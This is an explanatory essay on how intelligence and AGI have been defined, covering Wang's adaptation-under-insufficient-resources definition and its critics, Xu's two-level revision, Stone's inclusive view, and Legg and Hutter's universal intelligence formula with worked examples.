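# Should a Definition of Intelligence Separate Narrow AI from General AI? What Definitions Are for in AGI Research

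## What do "narrow AI", "general AI" and "definition" mean here?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to build machines that do what people call intelligent when a human does it. The field has no agreed definition of intelligence, and researchers have long argued over whether a good one should separate narrow AI from artificial general intelligence (AGI). Narrow AI means a system built or trained for one task or a small family of tasks, however well it performs them. AGI means an artificial system that can handle a very wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones, though researchers disagree about how wide the range must be and how well the system must perform.

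### Breadth and level of performance

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, played chess and did nothing else. Most people play far worse, but a person who learns chess can also learn to cook and later take up law. People also mostly adjust by themselves when a task changes. Ben Goertzel (2023) points out in *Generative AI vs. AGI* that a human usually has to reprogram or reconfigure a narrow system if its task changes even slightly.

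The contrast between narrow and general AI mixes up breadth, which is how many tasks a system handles and how varied they are, with level, which is how well it does each one. Deep Blue played chess at a very high level but had almost no breadth. An ordinary school-leaver can do many kinds of tasks, most of them at a modest level. Improving a chess program's play raises its level but not its breadth, so the program gets no closer to being general.

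Some of the field's vocabulary blurs the difference between how capable a system is and how general it is. An older name for general AI was "strong AI". In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel says he avoids that name partly because the opposite of "strong" is "weak", and Deep Blue, a narrow system, was strong at chess. "Human-level AI" has a similar fault. Computers already multiply large numbers far better than anyone can, so a machine that could do everything people can would far exceed them at many tasks. Goertzel therefore prefers "human-capable", meaning at least as good as people on every important dimension. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, also treats "highly capable" and "highly general" as separate requirements.

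Breadth also depends on whether a system can take on unfamiliar tasks, not just on how many tasks it can do, which is why the definition of AGI above mentions them. The language models of mid-2023 could do more kinds of thing than any one person, but Goertzel still classed them as narrow, or "closed-scope", because in his view everything they could do lay within what people had already put on the internet. His classification is contested and applies to the models of 2023, but the distinction between doing many tasks and being able to take on new ones does not depend on it.

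Nobody in the field seems to think a real system could be general without limit. Human intelligence isn't that general either. Pennachin and Goertzel, in *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, note that most people estimate probabilities badly in the abstract but much better when the same problem is presented as a familiar social situation. So the "general" in AGI has to mean something less than "everything", and researchers have defined it differently. Pei Wang (2007), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online introduction that he still updates, lists three serious readings. A general system might be able to solve every problem humans can solve, solve every problem any computer could solve in principle, or at least try any problem that someone can represent to it. In an earlier formulation that Wang wrote with Goertzel, an AGI "has the potential to solve any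 problem in any domain, given proper experience". This describes a capacity to learn, which a newly built system could have while knowing almost nothing.

### Where the term AGI came from

The founders of AI in the 1950s and 1960s wanted machines comparable to the human mind as a whole. The big projects with that aim fell short, including Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's General Problem Solver and, later, Japan's Fifth Generation Computer Systems. During the 1970s and 1980s, most researchers moved to problems in particular domains or single mental functions such as vision or planning. A leading textbook praised the field's later habits as the adoption of scientific method. In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Wang also sees a downside, because for a long time "thinking machine" and "general-purpose intelligence" were taboo topics and the field had settled for building smart tools.

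The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in a paper about arms races, Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997). Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, wrote it for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. He meant AI systems that equal or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and could take over from people in nearly any phase of "industrial or military operations". They need not be conscious. Gubrud cared about whether machines could replace human brains in running a mine, flying an aircraft or planning a battle, because he thought that people, who get tired and resist being herded into wars, had limited military production. Burnell and colleagues quote this definition without the words "industrial or military", which makes it look more like a general account of intelligence than it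 was.

The people who spread the term did not know of Gubrud's paper. Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on ambitious approaches to AI under the provisional title "Real AI". Goertzel thought the title would cause trouble because narrow AI is real too, so he emailed friends to ask for a better one. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Burnell and colleagues, including Legg, date this to 2001, but Goertzel remembers it as about 2002. Voss (2002), *Essentials of general intelligence*, a chapter that went online in August 2002, used both names when it announced the coming book as *Real AI: New Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*. The book, Goertzel and Pennachin's *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007), came out in print at the end of November 2006. Its title recalled the "g factor", the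 general mental ability that psychologists try to measure with IQ tests.

A research community formed around the name. About forty people attended a workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, in 2006. An annual conference series began in Memphis in 2008, and a journal followed in 2009. In a 2013 interview with Luke Muehlhauser, *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, Goertzel recalled that he learned at the workshop how many AI researchers had been pursuing AGI projects quietly because they feared for their reputations. He also said that one of his main goals had been to attract money and collaborators for his own projects.

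These researchers disagreed about what AGI was and how to get there, but they agreed that intelligence should be studied as a whole. Wang writes that many of them regarded AGI as simply the original AI, with a "G" added to distinguish it from the problem-specific work that had taken over the name "AI". The term was therefore used to set their work apart from narrow AI before it had a definition. This probably explains some of the insistence, among people who came into the field this way, that a definition of intelligence must exclude narrow AI.

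### Kinds of definition

A dictionary definition describes how people already use a word. Pennachin and Goertzel quote one for intelligence: "The capacity to acquire and apply knowledge". A working definition is a researcher's provisional statement of what they will mean by a word, chosen to guide their research. Wang applies this distinction to the term "AI", whose dictionary definition, he suggests, is whatever AI researchers have been doing. This helps a conference reviewer decide whether a submission belongs to the field, but a team that adopted it as a research goal would end in chaos, because AI researchers have been doing so many unrelated things. Wang's own working definition of intelligence, adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources, is a proposal about what to study, so a survey of how people use the word could not refute it.

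Rapaport (2020), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, makes nearly the same division under the names "backward-looking" and "forward-looking". He adds that scientific definitions change. Scientists first conceived of atoms as indivisible, and kept calling them atoms after learning that they were not. He also doubts that any one-sentence definition can give more than a quick overview. Understanding a subject properly, he argues, takes at least an encyclopedia article, and perhaps a whole research programme.

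An operational definition states the test or measurement used to decide whether, or to what degree, a term applies. Burnell and colleagues offer something close to one for general intelligence. They list ten mental faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition. Researchers would give an AI system a set of tasks for each faculty, give the same tasks to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, and report the percentage of people the system outperforms on each faculty. To decide from these ten scores whether a system is AGI, researchers would also have to choose a threshold, such as the human median or the 99th percentile on all ten faculties.

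Some tests, though, are not definitions. In Alan Turing's 1950 imitation game, a computer has to converse in writing so well that a judge cannot tell it from a human. As Wang points out, Turing proposed this only as a sufficient condition for thinking, although the public has widely taken it as the definition of AI. A machine that failed might still be thinking in some way very different from ours.

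The three kinds of definition overlap. A team can adopt an operational definition as its working definition, and a working definition that enough people use will end up in the dictionary.

### Carnap's four requirements

If a working definition is a choice, some choices should be better than others. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap took up this problem in 1950, before trying to make the concept of probability more precise. He called replacing a vague concept with a sharper one "explication", and he set four requirements for the new concept.

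The new concept should be similar to the old one in its main uses, and it should be exact, fruitful and simple. Carnap called a concept fruitful, roughly, if scientists can use it to state many general laws, or mathematicians many theorems. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* notes that simplicity ranks below the other three.

Wang applies these criteria to intelligence. He takes similarity to rule out any definition that an average human being would fail, that only a human being could meet, or that is loose enough to include a program for sorting lists. Exactness counts against defining intelligence in terms of "mind", "thinking" or "consciousness", which are no clearer. He thinks a fruitful definition should help engineers decide which features of human intelligence to reproduce and which to leave out. He values simplicity because a simpler concept is easier to use.

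The requirements can conflict. The everyday concept of fish once included whales, but biologists excluded them because a narrower concept was more useful for research. This made the concept more fruitful but less similar to the everyday one, a change Carnap thought justified, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*. But each requirement is a matter of degree, and the list includes no rule for weighing one against another. Wang concedes that researchers set those weights subjectively.

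For the same reason, Carnap held that an explication is never simply correct or incorrect, and that one vague concept can have several precise replacements for different purposes. His own work on confirmation provides an example. When scientists say that evidence E "confirms" a hypothesis H, they may mean that H is now likely, so that the probability of H given E, written P(H | E), is above some fixed threshold. Or they may mean that E has made H more likely than it was, so that P(H | E) > P(H). Suppose a medical test raises the chance that a patient has a rare disease from one in a thousand to one in fifty. The result confirms the disease only in the second sense, because the patient is still unlikely to have it. Carnap showed that a well-known paradox about confirmation arose because its premises mixed the two senses.

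Peter Strawson, a philosopher of ordinary language, objected that to replace an everyday concept with a scientific one is "to change the subject", not to solve the original problem. Carnap answered that many such problems exist only because the everyday concept is muddled, and should disappear once it is replaced. Strawson's objection has some force for intelligence, because a researcher who picks a definition because a convenient test exists may get exact results about something few people would call intelligence. The objection is weaker when the researcher states what the new concept is for.

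### Three jobs for one definition

People in this debate want a definition of intelligence for at least three purposes. Some want it to separate narrow AI from general AI, with Deep Blue on one side and a person on the other. Engineers may want it to guide what they build. Others need it to measure progress, by comparing two systems or this year's system with last year's.

The "employment test", which the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson proposed in 2005, shows how a definition can serve one of these purposes well and the others badly. It measures progress towards human-level AI by the fraction of ordinary human jobs that machines can do acceptably. On a list of 1,000 jobs, 400 separate programs that each do a different job would score 40 per cent, and so would a single system that has learned 400 of the jobs and could go on to learn more.

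That result is sensible for someone who wants to know how much paid work machines could take over, and the figure is easy to follow from year to year. But the test doesn't separate narrow AI from general AI, since 400 narrow programs get the same score as one broad system. It also gives an engineer little help, because it specifies which jobs count but not whether to build one learner or 400 specialists, and the two designs might share almost no components. Requiring a single system to do all the jobs would still not separate narrow from general AI, because the first company could put its 400 programs behind one menu and call the result a single system.

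## Should a definition of intelligence exclude narrow AI?

Wang's *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (August 2019) makes the fullest argument for a definition that excludes narrow AI. Wang takes Carnap's call for exact concepts as a demand for a boundary, and his abstract lists "drawing a sharp boundary" among the marks of a good definition. He puts ordinary computer programs outside this boundary. Despite their practical value, he thinks they have no intelligence, rather than a small amount, because they work on a different principle from the human mind. He also thinks a definition that included them would give researchers no new idea to work with.

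The editors of the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* invited 110 experts to comment on the article. *Special Issue “On Defining Artificial Intelligence”* (Monett, Lewis et al., 2020) appeared in March with twenty commentaries and a response from Wang. The commentators included Shane Legg and François Chollet, who had proposed their own definitions, and the reinforcement-learning researcher Richard Sutton. Opinions varied a good deal. In *Discretionarily Constrained Adaptation Under Insufficient Knowledge & Resources*, Thórisson (2020) called Wang's definition the most important so far, while Rapaport complained that Wang had defined intelligence but not AI.

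### The case against defining intelligence by problems solved

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, said that intelligence usually means "the ability to solve hard problems". People judge each other this way, and an engineer who wants useful machines has good reason to judge machines this way too. Wang objects that someone then has to say which problems require intelligence.

A definition could count every computer program as intelligent, but then sorting a list would take intelligence and AI would be another name for automation. Wang asks why anyone would then need a second word for it. Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford came close to this view in 1995, when they suggested that every part of computer science belongs to AI.

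The other common answer is that intelligence is needed for problems that only human minds can solve. By that rule, a problem stops requiring intelligence as soon as a computer can solve it. Beating the world chess champion would have required intelligence only until a computer did it in May 1997, although the game had not changed. An old saying in the field, "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet", describes the AI effect, the habit of no longer calling a task a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it.

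A third option is to fix a list of problems in advance and keep problems on it after they are solved. Nilsson's employment test does this with human jobs. Wang asks in reply why those problems need intelligence when others don't, and their usefulness is a weak answer. His argument is weaker against definitions based on how wide a range of problems a single system can handle, because those need no special list.

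He also appeals to ordinary usage. People don't usually call it intelligent to solve a problem by trying every possibility, even when this works perfectly. They associate intelligence with flexibility and creativity, so they seem to care how a system reaches its answers as well as whether the answers are right.

Thórisson uses this point to explain the AI effect, in which sceptics stop treating a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. Thórisson thinks the sceptics are noticing a real feature of these programs, even if they can seem to be arguing in bad faith. When developers write a program by ordinary methods and it runs by ordinary methods, the developers have done the figuring out, and the program is just software. Researchers may call it AI for a few decades, but eventually mainstream computer science adopts it and people recognise that it was always ordinary software.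 On this account, Deep Blue needed no intelligence of its own to play chess, because IBM's engineers supplied it.

This explanation fits hand-written programs well. But Thórisson argues from the definition and gives no data on how people use the word, so it's still possible that people stop calling programs intelligent because they get used to them. A program that worked out its own methods and then became commonplace would test the two explanations. If people stopped calling that program intelligent too, familiarity would be the better explanation.

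### Wang's definition, part by part

Wang starts from computation as computer scientists understand it, in which a programmer specifies the right output for each input, finds a step-by-step procedure for producing it, and turns the procedure into a program. This fails if nobody can say exactly what the right output is, if nobody knows a procedure, or if the known procedure takes too long. People face problems like these all day and mostly manage. Wang thinks "intelligence" refers to handling such problems, and he defines it as an information-processing system's ability to "adapt to its environment while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources".

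For Wang, a system has sufficient knowledge if it knows a procedure that solves the problem perfectly, and sufficient resources if it has what it needs to run that procedure, above all enough time. He spells out insufficiency as three conditions, all of which a country vet meets: the system must be finite, work in real time and be open.

A finite system has roughly constant speed and memory over any given period, so it has to manage them. The vet can't remember every case or read every journal. Every physical machine is finite, but Wang includes the condition mainly because many theoretical models of intelligence leave it out.

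Working in real time means that new tasks can arrive at any moment, even when the system is busy, and that a solution loses value with delay. For example, a farmer may call about a difficult calving while the vet is operating on a dog, and a correct diagnosis won't help if the cow dies before the vet can make it.

A system is open if it accepts tasks whatever their content, as long as they come in a form it can take in. For example, a vet might have to treat an iguana for the first time. The vet still has to do something sensible, and may have to give up an old belief if the iguana's case contradicts it.

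Wang applies these conditions to the system's situation as a whole, not to every task. The vet knows enough to give routine vaccinations and can still count as intelligent, though that work doesn't show the vet's intelligence. Wang also holds that the insufficiency exists when work on a task begins, whatever the system has found out by the end, so curing the iguana doesn't mean the vet had enough knowledge all along.

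The other half of the definition is adaptation, which Wang describes as using past experience to predict the future and using limited resources to meet unlimited demands. It has to happen within the lifetime of a single system, so evolution doesn't count. A species of moth can grow darker over many generations without any moth learning anything. Wang also counts attempts that fail. If the vet changes a treatment based on ten years of cases, and a new strain of the disease makes the change harmful, the vet has still adapted, because the change was reasonable given the experience available.

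Thórisson found the word "adaptation" too loose, since even sand adapts to the shape of a bucket. He proposed "discretionarily constrained adaptation", meaning that the system, or someone instructing it, can freely add constraints on how it adapts. One can tell an intelligent system to wash the dishes without breaking any, or to finish before noon, but one can't give evolution such instructions. Wang's lifetime condition already rules evolution out, so the amendment mainly adds the requirement that an intelligent system be able to take on arbitrary goals and set some of its own.

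### Constant ability as the opposite of intelligence

Under this definition, failing to solve problems does not make a system unintelligent. Wang says the opposite of intelligence is "having a constant and invariant ability", which people call instinct in animals and computation in computers.

Wang (2022), in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, expressed this in symbols, with S(t) as a system's problem-solving ability at time t, on any reasonable measure, and S′(t) as the rate at which that ability changes.

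- An ordinary program returns to the same starting state after every run, so S(t) = c, where c is a constant, and S′(t) = 0.
- In machine learning as engineers usually practise it, S′(t) is above zero during training and then falls towards zero, while S(t) levels off at some value c.
- In a system that never stops adapting, S(t) need not level off, and S′(t) itself is roughly constant.

Wang calls S(t) "skill" or "expertise". He thinks S′(t) is closer to what people mean by intelligence.

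This helps explain why a test that works for people can mislead when a researcher gives it to a machine. A system's score at a later time is its starting score plus whatever it has gained since:

S(tₙ) = S(t₀) + (gain between t₀ and tₙ)

Wang argues that people start life with fairly similar abilities, so someone who scores higher later has probably learned faster. Computer systems, however, can start at any level of ability. Suppose one program scores 95 on a test at release and 95 a year later, while another goes from 5 to 30. The test ranks the first program higher throughout the year, even though only the second has learned anything.

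The symbols don't fit the 2019 definition perfectly, because that definition counts attempts to adapt whether or not they succeed, while S′(t) measures results. If conditions change abruptly, a system can keep adapting sensibly while its score falls. The constant slope therefore works best as a simplification for environments that change slowly, which are also the ones where Wang thinks intelligence is worth having. A fixed procedure is simpler and more efficient where almost nothing changes, and neither a fixed procedure nor intelligence helps where everything changes unpredictably.

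Because Wang's definition doesn't depend on ability, it excludes a program that beats every human at chess if experience never changes how the program plays, and it could include a system that is bad at everything if that system keeps learning and is open to new tasks. Wang accepts both results. NARS, the reasoning system he designed around his definition, begins with few skills, and he advises against using it for any problem where the designer already has an efficient method. His definition doesn't suit someone who wants it to identify powerful machines.

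### Four systems on either side of the line

Wang has given his own verdict on some kinds of system. For others, one has to apply his conditions and see what follows.

| System | Does its ability change with its own experience? | Can it take on new kinds of task? | Is it intelligent under Wang's definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting routine | No | No | No (Wang's verdict) |
| Chess engine with a fixed program | No | No | No (application of his conditions) |
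| Language model with fixed weights | Only within a conversation | Yes | No (Wang's verdict, though he gives a different reason) |
| Language-model agent with a memory | Yes | Yes | Unclear, but closer (application of his conditions) |

A chess engine has insufficient knowledge and resources for perfect chess, because it can't follow every line of play to the end of the game and, in a match, has to move before its clock runs out. It fails the definition because it accepts only chess positions and doesn't adapt. If it falls into an opening trap on Monday, it can fall into the same trap on Tuesday. An engine that taught itself by playing millions of games did change with experience, but once its makers freeze it, it stops changing and is on the flat part of the machine-learning curve.

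A narrow system can also learn throughout its life. A spam filter that updates itself whenever its user marks a message as junk is adapting, but it fails the condition of openness because nobody can ask it to do anything except filter messages. The adaptation requirement excludes only systems that stay the same, so Wang needs openness to exclude narrow systems that learn.

In 2023, Wang argued in *Will ChatGPT and its successors be Artificial General Intelligence?* that a language model is not an intelligent system because it imitates human language behaviour. He wrote that it summarises people's solutions to problems and doesn't solve the problems. Part of his evidence was that ChatGPT reasoned well in some cases and got confused in others, often depending on how much training data it had, whereas a logical inference is valid whatever its subject. That evidence came from the models of early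 2023 and doesn't apply to later ones.

Another argument, which Wang did not use there, is that a plain language model has fixed weights. It returns to the same state after each conversation, just as an ordinary program does after each run. Better performance would not affect this argument, because a model that answered every question correctly would still have a constant ability.

But the model's behaviour does change within a conversation. A user can explain the rules of an invented card game, correct the model's first few moves, and then see it play properly. This counts as adaptation if the system's lifetime is a single conversation, but not if it is a year of conversations. Wang requires adaptation within a lifetime but doesn't say how to count lifetimes for software that thousands of people run at once. People with severe amnesia raise a similar difficulty, since they can follow a conversation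 but form few lasting memories, and hardly anyone would say they have no intelligence.

An agent is a program that lets a language model take a series of actions towards a goal. Some agents save notes that they read later. Suppose an agent fails to book a train because the website rejects its date format. It makes a note of this, reads the note the next day, and succeeds. The model's weights haven't changed, but the whole system includes the notes, and its ability has grown through its own experience.

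The fixed weights needn't disqualify the agent, because NARS has a fixed part too. Wang builds in NARS's inference rules and control routines, and it gets its beliefs and most of its skills from experience. But the agent's weights also contain many beliefs, which it can override with a note but can't revise. It would meet the real-time condition only if it could take on new tasks while busy and trade quality against deadlines, and agents vary in this. In the talk *Fundamental Limitations of Large Language Models in Reasoning*, Wang (2025) still described intelligence as adaptation under these conditions, and mentioned agents only briefly, to ask which goals they act on. The definition doesn't specify how much an agent would have to learn from its notes to count as intelligent.

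### Resilient experts and fragile geniuses

Crosby and Shevlin (2020), in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, agree with Wang that completing tasks isn't enough for intelligence. A nematode worm, for example, thrives with very simple strategies because its goals are simple and its surroundings stable. But they think his definition wrongly excludes two other kinds of system.

One is the "resilient expert", which has so much knowledge and so many back-up methods that it doesn't run short of knowledge or resources. The example is a bee finding its way. It uses landmarks and the position of the sun, can use the polarisation of light on overcast days, and also keeps track of the speed and direction of its earlier movement. The bee rarely if ever lacks the resources for this task, yet Crosby and Shevlin see its complex equipment as a sign of intelligence.

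Wang's conditions concern the overall situation, so he could reply that a bee with all the knowledge and resources it needs for navigation may still lack them in other domains. Crosby and Shevlin anticipate this reply. They think one can reasonably imagine an expert who has abundant knowledge and resources in every domain and is still intelligent.

Whether the expert counts as intelligent depends largely on how it acquired its expertise. Crosby and Shevlin call its resilience a hard-won achievement that rests on heavy investment, but they don't say whether that investment came through learning or evolution. A bee has to learn the landmarks around its own hive, which is adaptation within a lifetime. Its ability to use polarised light is presumably inherited, in which case it is a product of evolution and Wang would call it instinct. Wang can still count a human expert as intelligent after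 nothing in the job is surprising any more, because he defines intelligence as a capacity and the expert could still learn a new job.

The difficult case is an expert that can do everything except learn. Wang would say that it has expertise but no intelligence. Thórisson's argument suggests that no such expert could exist in the physical world, because even an hour's walk through a city involves far too many interacting variables for anyone to work out and store the right responses in advance. This gives researchers a good reason not to worry about the case, but it doesn't show that Wang has the concept right. If such an expert did exist, many people would surely call it intelligent, and a definition that excluded it would be less similar to the everyday concept. Wang accepts that similarity is only one aim of a definition.

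The other counterexample is Crosby and Shevlin's "fragile genius", a composer who writes dazzling symphonies but can't reliably get food, clothes or even the materials for composing. The composer depends entirely on a cooperative environment and adapts badly when knowledge and resources run short. They add that most of us are fragile geniuses, because without our culture and technology we would struggle to find food or treat an injury.

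This example seems weaker. There is no known procedure for writing a great symphony, and the composer can't try every arrangement of notes, so composing is work with insufficient knowledge and resources. Wang also counts attempts to adapt, so failure at shopping doesn't show that the composer isn't adapting. And a modern person who would starve in a forest has spent years learning to live in a city. The example would count against Wang only if the composer never learned from experience, even in music, and produced symphonies by a fixed routine, which would make it the same kind of case as the chess engine.

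Crosby and Shevlin conclude that the definition should give more weight to the complexity of tasks and the ability to solve them, while keeping insufficiency as its main theme. Wang's online book *A General Theory of Intelligence* goes a little way towards this by defining intelligence as a system's ability to "achieve its goals with insufficient knowledge and resources", which includes success, whereas his 2019 definition includes only adapting. Giving task ability a larger role would count the bee, and perhaps the chess engine, as intelligent. It would also bring back the question of which tasks count, which Wang's definition was meant to avoid.

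### Stone's complaint about exactness

Peter Stone, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, accepts Wang's definition as one among several, and sees no need to separate AGI from the rest of AI. In *A Broader, More Inclusive Definition of AI* (2020), he also objects that the definition fails Wang's own test of exactness because the one-sentence version can't be understood on its own. A reader who sees only "adapt to its environment" wouldn't know that it involves requirements about beliefs or tasks, and "insufficient knowledge and resources" becomes clear only through the two and a half pages of explanation that follow.

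Length alone isn't a serious fault in a definition. Thórisson argues that for something as complex as the mind, a long working definition is often better than a short one, because a short one may omit something essential and lead researchers to study a different subject without noticing. Wang (2019) also gives a partial answer, which is that a definition of intelligence can't be completely formal because the concept has to apply to real things, and that even a formal definition has to be interpreted before it can be used. For example, people still argue about how to apply probability theory, although its axioms are exact.

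A better test of exactness is whether two people who have read the whole explanation would classify systems the same way. They would agree about the sorting routine, the spam filter and the vet. They might well disagree about a language model partway through a long conversation, or about an agent with a notebook, because the explanation doesn't specify how to count a program's lifetime or whether a system's tools are part of it. Stone's complaint is therefore right about some systems, though not because the explanation is long. These cases were easy to overlook in 2019, but they now include some of the systems people most want to classify.

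### How Xu redrew the line

*What is Meant by AGI?* (Xu, 2024) tried to keep Wang's main idea while making room for machine learning. Bowen Xu, who works in Wang's department at Temple University, replaced one boundary with two by defining intelligence and general intelligence separately. He defines intelligence as the capability to adapt to an environment with limited computational resources. General intelligence is the same capability in an *open* environment, meaning one that may change fundamentally and sets no clear limit on the problems to be solved.

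The main difference between Wang's definition and Xu's is the change from "insufficient" to "limited". Limited resources can still be enough for the task at hand, as Wang noted in 2019 when he compared his view with Herbert Simon's "bounded rationality", the idea that people make decisions with limited information and time. A system with limited resources can get by if it accepts only tasks it can already handle. Wang's condition rules this out, while Xu allows it for intelligence but not for general intelligence. Xu argues that limited knowledge and resources will turn out to be insufficient in an open environment, so Wang's definition of intelligence is nearly the same as Xu's definition of general intelligence.

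The spam filter now counts as intelligent, but not as generally intelligent. A calculator still doesn't count as intelligent, and neither does a program that solves problems by brute-force search, however hard the problems are. A microbe would count if it could learn. Xu uses learning to decide whether a system is intelligent, and openness to decide whether its intelligence is general or narrow.

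Xu also defines adaptation more precisely than Wang does. In a relatively stable environment, the system's performance should tend to improve on some measure, and its internal state should change in certain directions. An observer can check for these changes without having to judge an attempt apart from its results. Xu accepts the odd consequence that a typical machine-learning system shows intelligence while its makers are training it but none when they test it afterwards, even though it is most capable by then.

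Xu's definition also requires an AGI to satisfy "certain principles", which Xu deliberately leaves unspecified. A neuroscientist might include a rule for how connections between neurons change, and a cognitive scientist might include an account of perception and planning. A researcher who cares only about performance might include nothing. Xu also moves the disputed parts of Wang's definition, such as the requirement to work in real time, into these unspecified principles. This makes the definition easier for everyone to accept, but it leaves some of the old disagreements unresolved. Two researchers could both adopt it and still disagree about an agent that learns from its notes but can handle only one task at a time, if only one of them counts working in real time among the principles.

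## Can one definition cover narrow and general AI as a matter of degree?

Wang and Xu use definitions to sort systems into kinds. On a rival view, intelligence is a matter of degree, like weight, so Deep Blue and a person both have some, and the person has more. The American roboticist James Albus asked for a definition of this sort in 1991, in a passage quoted in *What is Intelligence?* by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. Albus wanted the definition to cover both living things and machines, from an insect to Einstein and from a thermostat to the most sophisticated computer anyone could ever build.

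A thermostat has no intelligence on Wang's definition and a tiny amount on Albus's scale. A scale lets researchers compare any two systems, including two narrow ones. To separate narrow AI from general AI, they also need to choose a threshold, which will only work if general systems score higher than narrow ones.

### Stone's case for a single word

Stone holds what he calls a "big tent" view of the field. He thinks the word "AI" already covers both narrow and broad research, so nobody needs "AGI" to tell them apart. He prefers the definition in a 2016 report he wrote with colleagues for the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, a long-running Stanford project. It describes AI as "a science and a set of computational technologies" inspired by how people sense, learn, reason and act, though the technologies usually work quite differently. Both Deep Blue and a machine that could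 do everything a person can would fit this definition.

Stone worries that a narrow definition lets one group of researchers dictate what counts as AI. He also denies that AI is a single thing someone could build, and concludes that governments should regulate particular technologies, sector by sector.

Stone seems to be right about the name of the field. But a field whose name covers both narrow and general AI may still need separate terms for them, just as bridge engineers need the word "lorry" even though "vehicle" covers both lorries and bicycles. His definition also describes what researchers work on, not a property that machines have in different amounts, so it can't be used to rank Deep Blue against other systems. His advice on regulation works well for a program that reads X-rays, but less well for one that also drafts contracts and trades shares. Whoever has to regulate the second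 program has a practical reason to ask how general it is.

### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, expressed the idea of a scale as a formula. They began with psychologists' definitions, many of which describe an individual pursuing goals in surroundings that nobody could fully anticipate. They condensed these into the statement that intelligence measures an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of ...".

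An agent here is anything that receives information and acts on it, and an environment is whatever the agent has to deal with, including the task. After each action, the environment returns an observation and a reward, a number between 0 and 1. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, someone tosses two coins, and the agent wins a dollar if it correctly guesses how many heads will come up. With fair coins, the best policy is to always guess one head, but an intelligent agent would eventually notice if the coins were biased and change its guess.

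The formula for an agent's universal intelligence is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E

- π (pi) is the agent.
- μ (mu) is one environment.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, averaging over chance. It lies between 0 and 1.
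- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Σ means "add up", and Υ (upsilon) is the resulting score.

Some environments have to weigh more than others, because there are infinitely many and equal positive weights would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. If an IQ test asks what follows 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8 when k is 1, 2, 3 and 4, but it gives 58 next, and people still regard 10 as the intelligent answer. When simple environments weigh more, an agent that expects simple patterns will do better on average.

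Narrow systems rank low on this scale. Deep Blue gets a high reward in chess, but chess is complex enough to have a small weight, and Deep Blue gets little reward anywhere else. Legg and Hutter compare it with a very crude learner that keeps a table of its observations, actions and rewards, and usually repeats whatever worked best. This learner would play chess very badly but still score higher than Deep Blue, because it can exploit simple regularities in a huge number of environments. Legg and Hutter are less sure how people would score, since human brains are quite specialised for human senses, and they suggest that some learning programs might not be far behind people.

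They offer the formula as a definition, not a test. No program can compute K for every environment, so no one can calculate an exact score. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, describe the measure as computable only "asymptotically", meaning that estimates can approach the true value but may never reach it.

### A version with three environments

Suppose only three environments existed: a coin game, a maze and chess. If their shortest programs were one, two and three bits long, their weights would be 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Real programs would be far longer, but the arithmetic works the same way.

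| Agent | Coin game (weight 1/2) | Maze (weight 1/4) | Chess (weight 1/8) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin-game specialist | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Chess specialist | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.125 |
| Generalist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4375 |

The generalist scores far higher than the chess specialist, just as Legg and Hutter's crude learner outscores Deep Blue. But it scores lower than the coin-game specialist, which is as narrow as a system can be, so a higher score doesn't guarantee greater breadth. Equal scores don't show equal breadth either, because an agent that scored 0.875 in the coin game and zero elsewhere would get the same 0.4375 as the generalist.

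A perfect specialist's score is the weight of its one environment, while an agent that scores 0.5 everywhere gets half the total weight. The specialist therefore scores higher only if its environment weighs more than all the others combined, as the coin game does here (1/2 against 3/8). With a great many environments, this should hardly ever happen unless someone chooses the weights to produce it.

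### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language. A programming language with a built-in command for chess could describe the game in one word, while most languages would need pages. In Legg and Hutter's formula, an idealised computer called the reference machine serves as the language. They thought the choice of machine hardly mattered, because any universal computer can simulate any other if it is first given a translation program. Switching machines can therefore add no more to K than the length of that program. If the program is a few hundred bits long, it makes little difference to a K of several million.

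But each extra bit halves a weight, so ten extra bits divide it by about a thousand, and twenty by about a million. In the three-environment example, a change of two bits is enough to reverse the ranking without any change in the agents. If chess took one bit to describe on another machine and the coin game took three, the chess specialist would score 0.5, the coin-game specialist would score 0.125, and the generalist would stay at 0.4375.

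Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how much an agent's score can depend on the way environments are weighted. They imagined an environment in which the agent's first action determines whether it gets full reward forever or none at all. They gave this environment a weight of 0.999 and all the others a combined weight of 0.001. Any agent then scores above 0.999 if it happens to start with the right action, and below 0.001 if it starts with the wrong one.

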